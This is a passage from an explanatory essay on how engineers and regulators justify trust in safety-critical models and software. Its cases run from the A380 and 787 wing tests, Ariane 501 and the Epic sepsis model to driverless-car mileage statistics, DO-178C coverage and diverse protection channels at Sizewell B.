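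The next month, Noel Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company EADS, insisted that "the static test of the wing will not be redone", Flight International reported. He said Airbus had enough evidence to prove that the wing was good. Kingsley-Jones reported that the company was adding a small strengthening package to wings it had already built and redesigning the components for later ones. An Airbus engineer told him that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had not yet approved the reinforcements but "has approved our approach", and that formal approval would come with the certification documents. European and American regulators certified the aircraft on 12 December 2006 (newstodate.aero, *Airbus A380 now certified by EASA and FAA*, 2006).

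If Airbus did as Forgeard said, it never loaded a reinforced A380 wing to 1.5 times its limit load and relied on calculation for the last 3 percent. The American rule allowed for this. Under its wording at the time, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of structure*, the regulator "may require" an ultimate load test where tests to limit load might be inadequate. Under the FAA's later guidance, the need for another test after an early failure depends on how well engineers understand the failure and whether the test validates their analysis.

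This was a fairly safe use of calculation. The broken wings had shown where the weak point was and how far wrong the model was there, and the corrected model had to predict how almost the same wing would behave under almost the same load. The main risk was that the reinforcement would cause new problems by moving stress elsewhere or adding bolt holes. A different set of reinforcements did cause such a problem. EASA's *Wings* (2014), an order to inspect some A380s, describes cracks in the front spar, a main beam of the wing, that started at the attachment holes of reinforcing straps Airbus had added. A full-scale fatigue test, which loads the aircraft repeatedly as years of flying would, had revealed the cracks. EASA doesn't connect these straps with the 2006 failure.

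Static tests don't validate a model for everything that can go wrong with a wing, either. A model that predicts to within 3 percent when a wing will snap may never have been compared with measurements of how small cracks form. Claims Journal's *Factory, Design Flaws Caused A380 Cracks* (2012) reports that in January 2012, investigators studying microscopic cracks in A380 wings found a second, potentially more serious kind, up to two inches (5 centimetres) long. EASA refused Airbus's request for extra time to study the data and ordered inspections.

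### An unfamiliar material

A physical test of Boeing's 787, whose wings are made largely of carbon fibre instead of aluminium, revealed damage that the company's finite element models had not predicted. In May 2009, Aerospace Testing International reports, engineers in Everett, Washington, were running what they thought was a routine test to limit load. Just above that load, with the wings bent upwards by about 18 feet (5.5 metres), layers of carbon fibre began to separate where the wings join the body. They separated at the ends of the stringers, long stiffeners bonded to the skin of the wing. The models had missed this because the fasteners in the join were not passing on the load as the designers had intended.

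Boeing blamed manufacturing problems, but insiders blamed the design. Engineers cut U-shaped notches into the ends of the stringers and installed new fittings in 34 places. The repaired test airframe passed a second test to limit load on 30 November 2009, and a different 787 made the model's first flight on 15 December. The test airframe passed the ultimate load test on 28 March 2010.

The A380's wing failed 3 percent below ultimate load, in a mostly aluminium structure of a kind that manufacturers had analysed for decades. The 787's wing began to fail about a third below ultimate load, at a join between large carbon fibre parts, with which manufacturers had much less experience. The larger shortfall occurred in the less familiar structure, which is consistent with section 25.307, although two aircraft can't prove a general rule and the A380 was itself unusually large. If regulators had accepted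 Boeing's calculations without a test, the 787's fault might have been discovered in flight.

Airbus aims to certify structures "mainly through Virtual Testing", according to Harris (2019), an Airbus testing expert, in *The assessment of Smarter Testing for credibility and maturity*. Manufacturers now test at six levels, from small samples of material through panels and large components to the full aircraft. Harris's plan would keep physical tests at several of these levels, but mainly to validate the simulation rather than the structure. He also reported that Airbus had accurately predicted a failure on its A350 before the test took place. An advance prediction is better evidence than a match found afterwards, when engineers can adjust the model until it fits, but this report comes from a company that would save money by testing less.

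### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

If Airbus had designed the A380's wing to be 10 percent stronger than necessary, an error of 3 percent would not have mattered. The laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons rely on similar reasoning. They certify the weapons by comparing margins with uncertainties, because the United States has not carried out a full-scale nuclear test since 1992.

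For each step that the weapon depends on, physicists calculate the margin, which is the distance between the expected result and the point at which the step would fail. They then estimate how wrong both figures could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stage must release at least 10 units of energy to set off the next, and that the model predicts 14. The margin is 4. If the prediction could be off by 2 and the threshold by 1, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 2² + 1², or about 2.2. The margin is then about 1.8 times the uncertainty. A ratio close to 1 would be a warning, and the laboratory could then change the weapon to increase the margin or do experiments to reduce the uncertainty. It can compare its models with records of old nuclear tests and with new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

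A wing designed to break at exactly 1.5 times limit load has no margin, so nobody using this method would have accepted the A380's wing from calculation alone.

The ratio is less objective than it looks. If the two errors in the example might have a common cause, adding them directly would be more prudent, and would give an uncertainty of 3 and a ratio of only 1.3. Experts estimate the uncertainties partly by judgement, and secrecy keeps most outsiders from checking them. The old test records are also weaker evidence than they appear, because physicists used many of them to adjust the models. And the weapons become less like any that were tested as their materials age and the laboratories replace parts.

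Unknown failure modes are a more basic difficulty, since nobody can calculate a margin for a step that isn't on the list. Boeing's engineers could have calculated generous margins for every part of the 787's wing that worried them and still have missed the stringer ends. The method is therefore most convincing for a weapon that has changed little since its last full-scale test, roughly what the FAA would call a derivative structure. It would be a poor basis for certifying a truly new design.

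### Matching the evidence to the risk

A regulator can also demand more evidence for a model when more depends on it. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The agency defines a model's credibility as trust in its predictive capability. According to the consultancy RegDesk, it judges this trust for a particular "context of use" and considers the consequences of a decision based on a wrong prediction.

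Suppose a manufacturer makes a stent, a small metal tube that holds an artery open, in twelve sizes. It uses a model of the stresses in the stent to pick the size most likely to break, then bends that one millions of times on a test bench. If the model picks the wrong size, the test may still expose a weak design, and some safety remains even if it doesn't. If the manufacturer instead skips the bench test and relies on the model, a serious error could go unnoticed until stents break inside patients. The second use calls for much closer comparison with measurements, even though the equations and code are the same. Aviation regulators grade software in a similar way, asking for more rigorous development where a fault could do more harm.

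The FDA's framework also allows for an adequacy assessment before the work begins, in which the manufacturer considers whether its planned checks would be good enough if they met their goals. This assessment sets the pass mark that V&V 20 leaves out. Setting it in advance matters because a manufacturer that has already seen an 8 percent difference between model and measurement will be tempted to set the limit at 10 percent.

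Scaling the evidence to the risk is a sensible way to divide limited effort, but it doesn't make any model more accurate. It also depends on foreseeing the consequences of an error. A manufacturer that wrongly considers a component unimportant will check that component's model lightly and may never discover the mistake.

The guidance applies to models based on physics or on a known mechanism. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the guidance builds on another ASME standard, V&V 40, and excludes standalone machine learning models. Treating these separately makes technical sense because the laws of mechanics hold for a stent of an untested size as well as for a tested one. This gives an engineer some basis for extending a physics-based model to the untested size, but not a model that has only learned patterns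 from data. Slides from the FDA also describe hybrids, including machine learning models trained on the results of physics-based ones. Such a hybrid can reproduce the physics-based model's results almost perfectly and still be wrong about the stent, so a manufacturer would also have to compare it with measurements of real stents.

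## What past operation shows about a new version or a new setting

If doctors have implanted a stent in thousands of patients over ten years, its manufacturer has better evidence about it than any model could provide. But the manufacturer may change the alloy, or doctors may start using the stent in the leg, where it bends with every step. The record covers the original alloy in the original part of the body, so somebody has to argue that it still applies after either change.

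### Proven in use

Engineers who want to reuse software often argue that it is "proven in use", meaning that it has run long enough without failing to be trusted in a new system. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, found the guidelines for such arguments in the standard IEC 61508 sparse and sometimes misleading. To claim with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, an engineer needs about 460,000 hours without a failure, which is the 3/n bound with 4.6 in place of 3. One copy would take 52 years to accumulate those hours, but a thousand copies in customers' factories would take under three weeks, so a successful supplier can easily have them.

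The hours support the claim only if the new system runs the same software with the same distribution of inputs, and if the supplier knows about every failure. The last condition is hard to meet, because a customer whose controller freezes may restart it and not report the failure. If customers report one failure in ten, 460,000 hours without a complaint support only a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, ten times the claimed rate.

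Ladkin and Littlewood use maintenance modes to show why the inputs matter. A particular combination of inputs lets a technician switch some critical software into such a mode, in which it displays its internal data instead of doing its job. The supplier's records normally leave this out. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones. They therefore think the old and new distributions of inputs have to be identical, not just similar.

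Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client who wants to reuse an operating system that has run for 100 million hours without a failure. An operating system keeps state from start-up to shut-down, so a single trial is a whole run, and everything the system receives during that run counts as one input. That exact sequence probably occurs only once. They could not see how anyone would show that future inputs matched the recorded ones.

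Taken literally, their condition rules out nearly every proven-in-use claim, but a weaker one is sometimes enough. Suppose the software treats each demand separately, and no kind of demand is more than k times as common in the new setting as in the old. The probability of failure on demand is then at most k times as high, because each demand that triggers a failure occurs at most k times as often. Bicycles are 50 times as common outside the university, so the traffic-light detector that misses every bicycle fails 50 times as often there, which is the maximum under this bound. But if the new setting includes a demand that never occurred in the old one, the old record provides no evidence about how the software will handle it.

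### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight sequence of its first launch. Its guidance units and their software were practically the same as those on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), that software caused the loss.

Each guidance unit measured the rocket's motion and sent angles and velocities to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

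Part of the software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. This works only while the rocket stands still, but on Ariane 4 the designers let it run until about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but its engineers kept it. The board presumed they saw no reason to change software that worked well.

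The alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion. To keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, the horizontal value could not reach the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit 36.7 seconds into the sequence, about ten seconds before the alignment function would have switched itself off.

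The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind. This rule was meant for random hardware faults, for which a backup is a good remedy. But the standby unit was running the same software on the same flight and had already shut down for the same reason 0.05 seconds earlier. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

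No number of further Ariane 4 flights would have revealed this fault, because none could have produced the value that triggered it. The board said the supplier could have exposed it on the ground by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

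Engineers had a second opportunity to find the fault in their closed-loop simulations, in which the main computer's steering commands changed the simulated flight and the new motion was fed back to the computer. They had planned to include the real guidance units but decided in 1992 to use software substitutes, arguing that the units should already be fully qualified, that the test signals would not be precise enough, and that real units could not simulate failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid. But it objected that the simulations were also supposed to check the whole system for Ariane 5, so assuming that earlier tests or use on Ariane 4 had validated the units was risky. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

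The board recommended closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible. It also wanted engineers to state the operating limits of every critical device and identify the assumptions in its code about input values. Knowing these limits and assumptions gives engineers a practical way to use an old record. An engineer who knew the largest horizontal value the unit could handle could have compared it with the new trajectory without waiting for a test.

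### The Epic sepsis model

Nobody can write down such limits for a statistical model trained on patients' records. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score exceeds a threshold set by the hospital.

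Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis, and the model missed 67 percent of those even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. By these figures, about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

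The change of hospital does not explain the whole gap, because the test oracle also changed. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. His team used clinical criteria, which they considered more meaningful to hospitals and patients.

Other studies also show that the setting matters. The meta-analysis pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The setting can also change while the software and the building stay the same. In April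 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses were getting too many. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, this may have happened because the new mix of patients made the model less accurate, or because the model was correctly flagging far more very sick patients than the staff could handle.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had tuned the new version. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, which agrees well with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original version, run silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and lower than the new version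 at every site.

Even so, the sites differed in ways that a hospital could not have learned from Epic's figures. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare needed 37, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. At these thresholds, 13 to 26 percent of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan this excluded 30 percent of the sepsis cases from the study, so the AUC does not cover them.

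The new study's oracle also has a weakness. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them. This could make the model seem more accurate than it is. The effect was probably small, because the sepsis rate at each site stayed about the same after the new model was introduced. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to validate the model on its own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

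### Miles without a death

Michigan could check the new model locally because it recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months. Developers of driverless cars have a harder task if they want to know how often their cars kill people, because deaths are so rare. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.09 fatal outcomes per 100 million miles. The 3/n bound, with 2.996 as the more exact value of 3, gives the number of miles n that a car has to cover without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does better:

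n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published this figure in 2016. Strigini (2021) repeats their illustration that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would pass the test only one time in twenty. A car ten times safer would still have about a one in four chance of at least one death during the test, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

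Prior knowledge can reduce the distance a car must be driven. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a conservative Bayesian calculation in which 69 million miles are enough if the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. It is hard to imagine what could justify that confidence for a new design.

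A fleet's rate of less severe crashes can be measured much sooner than its rate of deaths. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would cause about half a death on average, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have a 58 percent chance of causing none. A record of no deaths at that distance is therefore almost no evidence about the fleet's death rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over the same distance and the fleet has 50. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is fair only if the human drivers used similar roads at similar times and their crashes were recorded as thoroughly as the fleet's. Even then, it doesn't show that the fleet would cause fewer deaths, because a car could be good at avoiding slow collisions in town and still be dangerous at high speed.

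Developers have also counted disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the trend in disengagements per mile is useful for planning, but that nobody should base a safety decision directly on projecting it forward. The rate could fall because the car has improved, but also because the company has moved to easier streets or its drivers have become less alert.

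A single rate for all miles can also hide conditions in which a system performs poorly, which matters when a fleet moves to a new city. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a system's working conditions into situations, such as a rainy night with strong wind, and estimate a machine learning component's failure probability separately in each. They tried this on a program that detects people and vehicles in camera images, and found weak spots that the overall rate had not shown. A developer with such figures can predict the effect of a wetter climate by giving more weight to the rainy situations, assuming that rain affects the component in the new city as it did in the old one. The method also needs much more data, because each situation needs enough trials of its own.

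### Evidence after an update

The 275 million miles have to come from one version of the car. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* that, under the usual statistical methods, any change to the software or its use voids the earlier evidence. The count of miles then restarts with every update, just as test hours do after a bug fix. This is the safest rule, but developers update driverless cars so often that no version would collect enough miles, and it seems wasteful to treat a slightly improved car as if nobody had ever driven it.

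Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Successful operation of the old version can raise confidence in the new one, but it can also lower it. The assessor's 10 percent of doubt may apply mostly to the case where the old version is excellent, because an excellent version is hard to match. As the old version's successes accumulate, it becomes more likely that the old version is excellent, and therefore that the new one is worse. In one example, the worst-case confidence in the new version began to fall after about 500 million successful demands on the old one.

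This problem disappears if the assessor can be 90 percent sure of the improvement however safe the old version was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. An engineer might achieve it by adding an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action, so that the new version fails only on demands where the old one would have failed. The remaining 10 percent of doubt allows for mistakes in the design or the analysis.

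Success with the old version then always helps, but however long that version has run, the worst-case confidence that the new one meets its target cannot rise above 90 percent until the new one has been in operation itself. If the target is 1 failure in 1,000 demands, 1,000 failure-free demands on the new version would raise that confidence to about 96 percent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related work that also uses prior confidence that the software has no faults, and notes that earlier operation helps when data on the new version are scarce.

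Retraining a neural network does not fit this pattern. The retrained network may recognise cyclists more reliably but misjudge lorries that the old version handled well. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine learning system might only make its failure probability go up and down. Adding a monitor does not always make a system safer either. An extra shutdown channel in a reactor can only reduce the number of missed shutdowns, but a monitor that makes a car brake for no reason may cause it to be hit from behind.

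### Building confidence in stages

Bishop and colleagues suggest that before a company puts 20 cars on the road for a year, it only needs to be confident that they will complete the year without an accident. It doesn't need to know their accident rate over the next 275 million miles. If the cars have no accidents that year, the company has evidence to support running a larger fleet or operating for a longer period.

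The calculation is the same as in the earlier example of a program that might be perfect, but with accidents in place of failed demands. The table lists how confident an assessor must be at the start that no design fault in the system could ever cause an accident, to be 95 percent sure that an accident-free system will run for a further period without one.

| Further operation, as a multiple of operation so far | Starting confidence needed |
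|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

To predict over a period a hundred times as long as the record of past operation, the assessor has to start out about 95 percent sure, so the record adds almost nothing. It adds more to predictions over shorter periods.

In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, without an accident. If it started with 92 percent confidence, it can now be 95 percent confident of no accident in the next 600 vehicle-months. With the same five vehicles, that covers ten years. If the company adds ten vehicles a month, it covers only about 10 months, though the period lengthens again as the larger fleet gains experience. If the company adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never drops below 15.4 months. A regulator could use such figures to decide how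 fast a fleet may grow.

The argument depends on the chance of an accident per trip staying the same as the fleet grows. It will stay the same if neither the vehicles nor their use changes, which is plausible for driverless trucks in a mine. On public roads, updates, new cities and different weather can all change it. Bishop and colleagues say that evidence from older versions can still count if someone convincingly shows that each change left the vehicle at least as safe. But the staged record cannot show this, because it comes from before the change.

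The starting confidence also has to come from another source. A simple, thoroughly checked braking system in a mine might justify 92 percent confidence that it has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a car for public roads has no such fault. For early trials they use the weaker belief that the accident rate is very low, which has nearly the same effect over a short distance. A company that is 80 percent confident of this and wants 90 percent confidence in each stage could run one car for a month and then three cars the next month.

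The calculation no longer applies once the car's own driving causes an accident, because the accident disproves the belief that there was no dangerous fault. A small fleet in a mine may never have such an accident. A large fleet on public roads eventually will, even if it is much safer than human drivers, so Bishop and colleagues recommend using the method on public roads only in the early period of use.

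## How aviation and nuclear power justify designs that testing cannot confirm

An aircraft manufacturer can't build up a safety record gradually, as a mining company can by starting with five driverless trucks and adding more, because even the first commercial flight of a new airliner may carry hundreds of people. Regulators therefore want good reason to believe, before that flight, that the aircraft's systems will almost never cause a catastrophe, even though no practical test could demonstrate a rate that low. Nuclear regulators accept a much weaker claim for each computer system, which tests can support, and expect a different system to serve as its backup.

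### How a design reaches one in a billion on paper

In civil aviation, each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be expected to occur less than once in 10⁹ flight hours. Regulators explain the figure in their guidance on system safety. Airliners had historically had about one serious accident per million hours, and the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. For new designs to do no worse, all their systems together could cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours. Nobody can add up the contributions until a design is nearly finished, so the regulators assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit.

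Less severe conditions have looser limits. Engineers first ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or worked wrongly. The worst plausible effect determines both the limit and how much care they must take with the software.

| Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Usual software level | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | Every input to every decision |
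| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | Every decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | No requirement |

For hardware, engineers then calculate the chance of a system failure from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft loses pitch control only if all three of its flight computers fail or both of its power supplies do. From records of similar parts, engineers estimate that a computer fails once in 10⁴ hours and a power supply once in 10⁵. The chance that all three computers fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹², and the chance that both power supplies do is 10⁻¹⁰. The total is just over 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target, although nobody has seen either combination of failures.

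The multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently. Engineers therefore look for single events that could disable several parts at once, such as a burst tyre that cuts two cables running side by side. The regulations also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

If the three computers run the same software, a design fault could stop all of them together, as one did to both guidance units on Ariane 5. The calculation does not include this possibility. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that in conventional aircraft systems engineers allocate numerical targets only to hardware. The software guidelines intentionally omit failure probabilities and specify a rigorous development process instead. A claim of 10⁻⁹ for a computer-controlled system therefore combines a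 calculated figure for the hardware with a judgement that the software is good enough to leave out of the calculation.

### Assurance levels and test coverage

That judgement depends on the software's assurance level. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software guidance, lists 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. Developers must review the requirements, design and code, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do more of the checking. They must also be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to the requirements.

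Coverage rules set how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. Suppose a program permits reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, only if the pilot has pulled a lever and the wheels are turning on the left or on the right. At level B, the tests must make the whole condition true at least once and false at least once. Two tests with the wheels turning on both sides are enough, if the lever is pulled in one and not in the other. But if the programmer wrote "left and right" instead of "left or right", the program would still pass both tests.

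Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC. For each input, the tests must include a pair that shows that input changing the result by itself. Four tests achieve this here:

| Test | Lever pulled | Left wheels turning | Right wheels turning | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Permitted |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
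| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Permitted |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels. The program with "and" would fail test 1. Trying every combination would take eight tests, so MC/DC saves little here. But for a condition with ten inputs, MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

Engineers are supposed to write the tests from the requirements and only then measure coverage. If the tests don't run some of the code, either a test is missing or the code does something that is not in the requirements. Coverage and tracing can't show whether the requirements are right.

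Daniel Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* describes a 1993 accident in which an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. The aircraft had an interlock to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. In Jackson's simplified account, the software was required to block reverse thrust unless it received pulses from turning wheels, which the designers took to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. The runway was wet and the tyres slid over the water without turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust after the aircraft had landed. The software had met its requirement, so it would have passed a perfect set of MC/DC tests.

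Jackson recommends stating critical properties in terms of the world, in this case being on the ground, because people are then more likely to question a substitute such as wheel pulses. This would have given the designers a reason to ask when an aircraft can be on the ground without its wheels turning, although they would still have had to identify sliding tyres themselves.

### Whether process is evidence

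The best argument for this approach is that the resulting systems have worked well. Burns and Littlewood mention some aircraft flight control systems among those that extensive operation has shown to be very reliable, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. Many of these systems have flown for decades, in weather and with crews that no laboratory could reproduce.

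But even an excellent record doesn't confirm that the software meets the target. If a fleet has flown 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the 3/n bound puts the rate below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that bound is thirty times the limit. The record also comes too late to help the regulator who had to approve the first flight. And it doesn't show which activities made the software reliable. Aircraft manufacturers change their software slowly and reuse designs that worked, and pilots recover from some faults before anyone is hurt. Any of these may have contributed as much as the coverage rules.

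Jackson is sceptical of judging software by how people made it. He found no compelling evidence that using a given technique establishes the quality of the result. He called the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B, the previous edition of the aviation guidance, extremely costly and said studies had yet to substantiate its benefits. As an example of certification failing, he cites a radiation therapy machine in Panama that gave patients fatal overdoses in 2001, although the FDA had certified it. He wants developers to show directly that the finished system has its critical properties.

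His criticism is strong against anyone who treats level A as proof of a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, since nobody has measured how often level A software fails compared with level C. It is weaker if, following Littlewood and Strigini, one treats level A only as evidence that a program may have no dangerous fault at all. By the rule of (n + 1)/(n + 2), a developer whose last eight projects all turned out to have no dangerous fault has some basis for being 90 percent sure that the next one has none. This belief is far from certainty, and regulators don't ask anyone to state it, but records could support it and it becomes stronger as the new aircraft flies.

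### Modest claims for reactor protection

A reactor protection system is easier to justify than a flight computer. It rarely has to act, and it can make the plant much safer by stopping the chain reaction, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. This lets nuclear engineers claim only as much reliability for each computer-based system as they can support with tests, then add a second system that works differently.

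The usual British example is Sizewell B, whose computer-based primary protection system had to meet the tested limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. If the reactor needed an emergency shutdown once a year, a system that good would fail to provide one about once in 1,000 years on average. That isn't good enough by itself, so Sizewell B also has a secondary protection system that uses magnetic logic circuits and no software.

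The second system certainly helps, but it is hard to say by how much. If it also fails once in 1,000 demands, the two may still fail together more often than the one in a million obtained by multiplying the figures, because faults with a common cause can defeat both systems. According to the chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, the British nuclear industry allows nobody to claim a probability below 10⁻⁵ for such faults, a limit based on caution rather than measurement.

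### Why two failure probabilities cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two software systems can understate how often both fail together. Developers can have separate teams write different versions of a program from the same specification, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes, but some demands are harder than others for every version. Suppose 1 percent of demands are difficult, and each of two versions fails on a tenth of these and on nothing else. Each version then has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Even if the two versions fail independently on difficult demands, both fail on 1 in 100 of them, which is 1 in 10,000 of all demands. That is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying the two overall probabilities.

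In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile defence problem, all from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs, and more than one version failed on 1,255 of them. They rejected the assumption of independence because independent failures would have coincided far less often.

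A second version can still be useful. Burns and Littlewood point out that combining three versions by majority vote in the same experiment brought considerable benefits on average. They consider diverse versions a good way to achieve high reliability but a poor basis for claiming a particular figure, because an assessor must first find out how strongly the versions' failures are related. That is about as hard as assessing the whole system from scratch.

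*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how much can depend on the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. In its example, three versions run once a second, each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If nobody knows how their failures are related, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. To narrow that range, testers would have to show that two versions almost never fail together. If the system's failure rate must be below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rate at which each pair fails together must be too. Testing for that would take as long as the infeasible test of the complete system it was meant to replace.

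### A second channel that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby, a computer scientist, found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A does everything the plant needs and is too complicated for anyone to believe it has no faults. Channel B does very little beyond bringing the plant to a safe state, and it is simple enough that it might be perfect. The chance that both channels fail on a demand is then at most

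pA × pB

where pA is the probability that A fails on a demand and pB is the probability that B is imperfect.

Suppose A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and 1 in 100 channels as simple and as carefully checked as B has a fault. Any given B either has a fault or doesn't, and this doesn't change between demands. A fault in B doesn't make A more likely to fail on the next demand, so the chance that B is faulty and A fails on that demand is 1 in 100 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. This is an upper bound on the chance that both channels fail, because it makes the worst-case assumption that a faulty B fails every time A does.

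Burns and Littlewood apply the idea to systems that must finish each calculation before a deadline, such as flight controls. Channel A uses fast, complicated hardware and scheduling, and its engineers measure how long its tasks take. Channel B runs only the critical tasks, in a simpler way, and its engineers calculate an upper limit on how long each one could take. If A misses one deadline in 1,000 hours and there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis of B is wrong, both miss the same deadline at most about once in 100,000 hours.

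The difficulty is in finding the two numbers. An assessor never knows pA and pB exactly, and something that makes one of them worse than expected may do the same to the other. If the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, for example, A may fail and B may be imperfect for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a separate probability, C, that some common cause defeats both channels. The probability of failure becomes

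C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

The chapter on their approach works an example using the British claim limit of 10⁻⁵ for C and 10⁻³ for each of the others:

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

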